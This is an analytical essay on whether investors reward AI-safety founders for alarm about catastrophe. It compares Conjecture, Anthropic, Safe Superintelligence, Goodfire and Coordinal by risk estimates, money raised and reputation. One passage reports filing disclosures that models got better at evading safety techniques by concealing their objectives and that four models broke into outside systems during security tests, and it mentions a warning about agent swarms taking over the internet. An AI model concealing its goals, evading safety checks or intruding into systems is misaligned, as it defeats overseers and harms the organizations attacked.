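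These points are good evidence that many of the people giving warnings are sincere, but weaker evidence about investors, because a sincere warning can still make a company look exciting. Another reply, the EA Forum post *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech …*, says that if AI companies ever needed fear to attract investors, they "definitely don't anymore". Fear may still have helped earlier, when companies like Conjecture were raising their first money, and a commenter on the post suspected OpenAI of having used it that way.

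The usual form of the advertising theory fits Conjecture poorly, because the company mostly warned about other people's technology. It had no model as powerful as OpenAI's, so any free publicity went to its larger rivals. In one early exception, a reader noticed during launch week that Conjecture's website described it in capital letters as "an artificial general intelligence company", and Leahy replied that the copy was "overzealous" and would change soon. *The psychology of AI doom* describes a variant that fits better, in which the founder plays the savior by telling people that competitors' AI is dangerous but the founder's own will be safe. Conjecture's case for cognitive emulation followed this pattern, whatever the founders' motives, but the company had already raised its first money by the time it made that case.

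The strongest objection is that Conjecture's leaders were calling for a ban on superintelligence by June 2023. Leahy was still arguing for a global halt to the AI race years later, in Metacast's *The AI Doomers*. Warnings that AI is dangerous may raise the price of AI shares, but a ban would lower it. An investor might have $1 million in Conjecture and $50 million in other AI companies. If a ban would halve the value of those other companies, and Conjecture's campaign makes a ban one percentage point more likely, the campaign costs the investor $250,000 on average, a quarter of the stake in Conjecture. A founder trying to please such investors would warn about the danger without calling for a ban. This objection doesn't apply to the first investments, because the founders had not mentioned a ban when they launched the company in April 2022.

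Hogarth was willing to bear that kind of cost himself. His essay imagined a single secure facility where experts could try to build God-like AI. Trying to build it anywhere else would be illegal, and nothing could be sold until it was provably safe. He also supported turning Anthropic and its competitors into something like CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory, even though he owned shares in Anthropic at the time.

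## Do other safety companies show that investors reward alarm?

An investor can fund a founder who is alarmed about AI for reasons unrelated to the alarm. Investors reward alarm only if it helps the founder raise more money or raise it more easily.

The best evidence would come from companies with similar skills and products whose founders disagreed about the danger. Suppose two teams had trained equally good language models, and one chief executive put the chance of catastrophe at 80% and the other at 2%. If investors repeatedly paid more for the more worried team in such cases, alarm would be the most likely reason. Investors might also cite a founder's estimate as a reason for investing, although people don't always know or admit why they spend money. A rise in founders' estimates after they raised money could suggest that they had learned what investors like to hear. Steady estimates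 would not rule out a reward, because investors could be choosing founders who were already alarmed.

Nobody is known to have assembled a matched set like this. None of Conjecture's backers has publicly cited Leahy's pessimism as a reason for investing, and his predicted dates for AGI hardly changed after they invested. The estimates of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have been almost as steady. He put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10% to 25% in 2023 and at 25% in September 2025, while investors' valuation of his company rose from about $4 billion to $183 billion. The remaining evidence comes from comparing companies that differ in many ways besides alarm.

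### Five companies that raised money for safety

| Company | Founders' stated view of the danger | Money raised | What it offered investors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Leahy said he expected to die and the effort to fail; staff medians of 70% and 80% | Probably $20 million to $30 million by the end of 2023 | Language-model products that would pay for alignment research | Announced its closure in March 2026 |
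| Anthropic | Amodei: 10% to 25% | About $259 billion | The most powerful models, built carefully | Worth $1.5 trillion in November 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Extinction is possible; no public estimate | At least $3 billion, plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia | A single product, safe superintelligence | No revenue by July 2026 |
| Goodfire | No public estimate known | About $207 million by February 2026 | Tools for understanding and repairing models | Worth $1.25 billion in February 2026 |
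| Coordinal | Safety research needs to speed up; no public estimate known | $125,000 | A platform for automated safety research | Wound down in 2026 |

Only Leahy clearly meets a strict definition of alarm, which is saying that catastrophe is likely. Amodei considers it a serious possibility but much less likely than not. If investors gave more money to founders who thought catastrophe more likely, Conjecture should have raised far more than Anthropic. Instead, Anthropic has raised roughly 10,000 times as much as Conjecture.

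### Anthropic

Anthropic's early history is still the best evidence that investors do reward alarm. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded the company in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded work on threats to humanity's survival for years, led its first funding round, of $124 million, that May. Bankman-Fried led the next, of $580 million, in April 2022, the same month that Conjecture launched. People already worried about AI therefore supplied much of Anthropic's first $704 million, and they probably would have been less keen to fund a team that dismissed the danger.

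Investors gave more money to Anthropic than to Conjecture, although Conjecture's founders were more pessimistic. Bankman-Fried backed both companies, but his trading firm's stake of almost $500 million in Anthropic was far more than all of Conjecture's backers together are thought to have put in. Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI, while Conjecture's had led volunteers trying to reproduce it. That difference in experience seems a better explanation for the funding gap than the founders' levels of pessimism.

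The later money came from a much wider group. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it went public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing required before a company sells shares to the American public. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its public offering had raised about $93.5 billion, and that seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, had bought another $26 billion of shares. About $1.9 billion of this went to existing shareholders and the rest to Anthropic. The price of $83 a share was above the range the company had proposed, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

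Anthropic had warned these buyers in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and said that people inside the company shared this concern, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). It also warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that four Anthropic models had broken into other organizations' real systems during security tests. The section on risks took up 93 of 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The same section for SpaceX, a rival in AI, had taken up 38 of more than 250 pages.

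The offering's success shows that these warnings did not frighten off enough buyers to matter, but not that they attracted any. American law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders can sue if a company leaves one out. Anthropic's lawyers had a particular reason to be thorough. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* describes a week in which one Anthropic researcher quit with a public warning and another put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Commentary on The State of AI pointed out that if the company underplayed the danger, one of its own senior alignment researchers would be on record contradicting it.

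Two people who studied the filing disagree about how Anthropic presented AI's danger. Ortutay thinks that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" so that it would sound like a normal company. The page count is weaker evidence for Ortutay's view than it seems, because those pages also cover data centers, lawsuits and the loss of key staff. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic and its advisers did not expect more alarm to sell more shares. In September, however, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet.

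Investors' interest in sales is easier to observe than their response to risk warnings. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that traders lowered their valuation of Anthropic by about 4% on learning that its quarterly revenue had grown "only" 45% in three months. There is no comparable figure for the risk warnings, because Anthropic first published them along with its accounts and a change in price could reflect either. Anthropic later added new text on AI safety to an amended filing that also gave its third-quarter results, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

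### Safe Superintelligence

SSI is harder to explain if investors only want sales. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, one of Conjecture's first backers. A year earlier, Sutskever had co-written an OpenAI announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. SSI offered one goal, one product and one roadmap, with safety and capability advancing together, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心.

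SSI raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion, when it had ten employees. In 2025 it raised $2 billion more at a valuation of $32 billion. It may also have raised money quietly, because the data company PitchBook put its total at $7 billion before Nvidia invested, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026). In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake, reportedly worth $5 billion. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) noted that SSI still had no product. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first model might be close.

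SSI has "safe" in its name and nothing to sell, but its valuation may reflect Sutskever's standing as one of the most respected researchers in the field rather than a reward for alarm. IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes the valuation to his reputation. It adds that Nvidia invested after a rare look at SSI's secret research, so Nvidia evidently cared about the quality of the work.

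Thinking Machines Lab is the closest to a matched comparison with SSI. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started it without making the danger of superintelligence the center of the pitch. It raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a product. SSI had raised half as much in its own first round, at less than half that valuation. Investors valued SSI much more highly in its second round, so the comparison can favor either company depending on which SSI round is used. The two first rounds were also ten months apart, and prices for AI companies were rising fast. Still, Murati's round shows that a famous researcher could raise billions without a product and without first warning investors about extinction.

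### Goodfire and Coordinal

Goodfire sells interpretability, the research that Conjecture stopped prioritizing in 2023. Lee Sharkey, who led Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders, later joined Goodfire. Its founders raised $7 million in 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. They argued that nobody could reliably fix AI models without understanding how they fail. This is close to one of Leahy's reasons for expecting catastrophe, but customers can also see it as an engineering problem and buy a solution.

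Goodfire has raised about seven to ten times as much as Conjecture probably did, while expressing much less alarm and doing some of the same research. Its timing was also far better, because few businesses used large language models when Conjecture was looking for its first investors, and many did by 2025. Anthropic was among Goodfire's investors, so at least one investor had its own reasons to want interpretability research.

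Coordinal found an investor without good timing or an established reputation. Its founder had just finished the MATS program and wanted to build software to automate safety experiments. Coordinal argued that AI would inevitably speed up research, so safety research should benefit first. The team applied for several grants in 2025 and won none. An investor who had turned down an earlier pitch then agreed to invest $125,000, after a chance reintroduction through a shared office and a carefully written email.

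The money could cover two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for about six months at most. Coordinal joined a start-up accelerator, where the founder concluded that safety companies could raise large sums only by giving up much of their original aim. The safety companies that investors liked mostly sold security software that sits between AI models and the businesses using them. Early in 2026 Coordinal's system nearly tripled its average score on a set of AI research tasks, but a friend who tried the app could not work out how to use it. That April, Coefficient Giving turned down a request for $1 million, saying the applicant had too little research experience. By then the founder had burned out and decided to stop.

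### What tracks the money?

The founders' alarm is a poor predictor of how much the five companies raised. The most pessimistic founding team raised less than three of the others, and the chief executive of the company that raised the most gives a much lower estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Coordinal raised little, but its founders are not known to have published such an estimate, so its total is weak evidence either way.

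Technical reputation is a better explanation, especially for first rounds. It can explain why investors gave SSI $1 billion when it had ten employees, and why they gave Anthropic more than Conjecture. It also fits the reason Coefficient Giving gave Coordinal for its decision, although that decision was about a grant rather than an investment. Conjecture raised about as much as its founders' experience would suggest. They had built large models successfully, but were less well known than Sutskever or the people behind GPT-3.

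A product seems to matter more in later funding rounds. Anthropic probably could not have sold shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation without billions of dollars in sales. Conjecture had been trying to sell software for about three years when it closed, and had no known success to show new investors. SSI may yet prove an exception, but few founders could get Nvidia to invest after two years without revenue.

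Companies that planned to build frontier models raised the most, partly because those models are so expensive. Anthropic asked for billions because it needed chips and data centers, whereas Conjecture had promised not to push the frontier. The amount a company raises therefore reflects how much it planned to spend as well as how much investors liked it. Ranking the companies by valuation avoids some of this problem but gives much the same order.

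Companies with strong reputations also tend to have plans for frontier AI and access to rich investors. Five companies are too few to separate the effects of these traits, and the five were not independent of one another. Bankman-Fried and Hogarth each owned parts of both Conjecture and Anthropic, and Gross went from backing Conjecture to co-founding SSI.

### Building it safely, or not building it

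Two founders who believe AI is dangerous can draw opposite conclusions: one that investors should fund a careful team to build it, the other that nobody should build it. Both may give the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe, but only the first is offering something an investor can own.

Anthropic and SSI are both trying to build powerful AI. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls its arrival a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". If it is inevitable, refusing to build it only leaves the job to someone else. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. On his reading, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. *A Narrow Path* would have banned having AI improve AI.

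Anthropic does ask its investors to accept some limits. Its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company must also balance profit against a public purpose. Investors have accepted founders' control at a company that is far larger than Conjecture and intends to build the most powerful models it can.

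Conjecture started in 2022 with plans to train large models and sell products based on them. In 2023 it was developing cognitive emulation as a safer way to build AI, but its leaders also supported restricting AI development. Leahy signed the pause letter in March, and by June the company's leaders wanted a ban on superintelligence.

Conjecture was still both building and arguing against building in 2024, when the same people released *The Compendium* and a programming language within a few months of each other. The company left little public record in 2025, while Leahy kept warning interviewers that time was running out. He joined ControlAI in 2026, moving entirely to the side against building.

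The named investors all arrived in 2022, before the call for a ban. Conjecture's accounts suggest that it received more money by the end of 2023, but they don't show whether this was before or after June. No new investor is known after that. This would fit investors who like alarm from founders who are building AI but dislike it from founders who oppose building it. It would also fit investors who were judging the company by its products, since Verbalize had not succeeded and the company was starting again with business customers.

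A simpler reason to expect investors to favor builders is that someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence has no superintelligence company to sell shares in. Conjecture's position was possible only because it could offer a different kind of AI, and the value of that offer depended on cognitive emulation working. Comparing SSI with ControlAI would mostly show the difference between a company and a campaign. It would be fairer to compare builders who warn about catastrophe with builders who don't, which makes Thinking Machines a useful comparison.

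### How little one case can prove

Conjecture's fundraising is only weak evidence that investors reward alarm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a founder as alarmed as Leahy has a 30% chance of raising money if investors reward alarm and a 20% chance if they don't. Among 100 such founders in each situation, 30 would succeed in the first and 20 in the second, so 30 of the 50 successes would occur where investors reward alarm. For someone who considered the two situations equally likely, learning that Conjecture raised money would therefore increase the probability that investors reward alarm from 50% to 60%.

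Even that is generous, because it assumes that the person chose to look at Conjecture before knowing whether it would find investors. In practice, people discuss the company because its founders were both alarmed and funded. Someone who looks only at alarmed founders who raised money will see the same result whichever theory is true, and so should stay at 50%.

More successes don't solve this problem if the failures are missing. With the same invented chances, three alarmed founders who each raised money would raise the probability that investors reward alarm to 77%, as long as their results were independent. If seven others had asked and received nothing, including them would lower it to 57%. Even if investors did reward alarm, reaching 95% would typically take complete records of about 100 alarmed founders.

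Alarmed founders can look better at raising money than they are, because those who fail rarely leave a public record. We know about Coordinal's rejections because its founder wrote about them, and about Conjecture's disappointing 2022 round mostly because anonymous critics did. Many others presumably pitched investors, heard nothing and took a job. Investors seldom name the founders they reject, let alone give their reasons. Funding also helps successful founders get attention, as it probably did for Leahy.

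Pessimists can also disappear from the record earlier. Some never ask investors for money because they think nobody should build the technology. Others may tone down their fears when they meet investors. An unnamed researcher accused Leahy of stressing products to investors and, if the researcher remembered correctly, Leahy toned down his fears in this way. A founder who does this might count as an alarmed person who raised money, even though the investors heard a fairly ordinary sales pitch.

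Venture capital firms and accelerators could provide much better evidence, because they have applications from founders they rejected as well as those they funded. Readers who did not know which applications had succeeded could score each one for alarm, and researchers could then compare funding rates among teams with similar experience and products. No such study of AI companies appears to exist.
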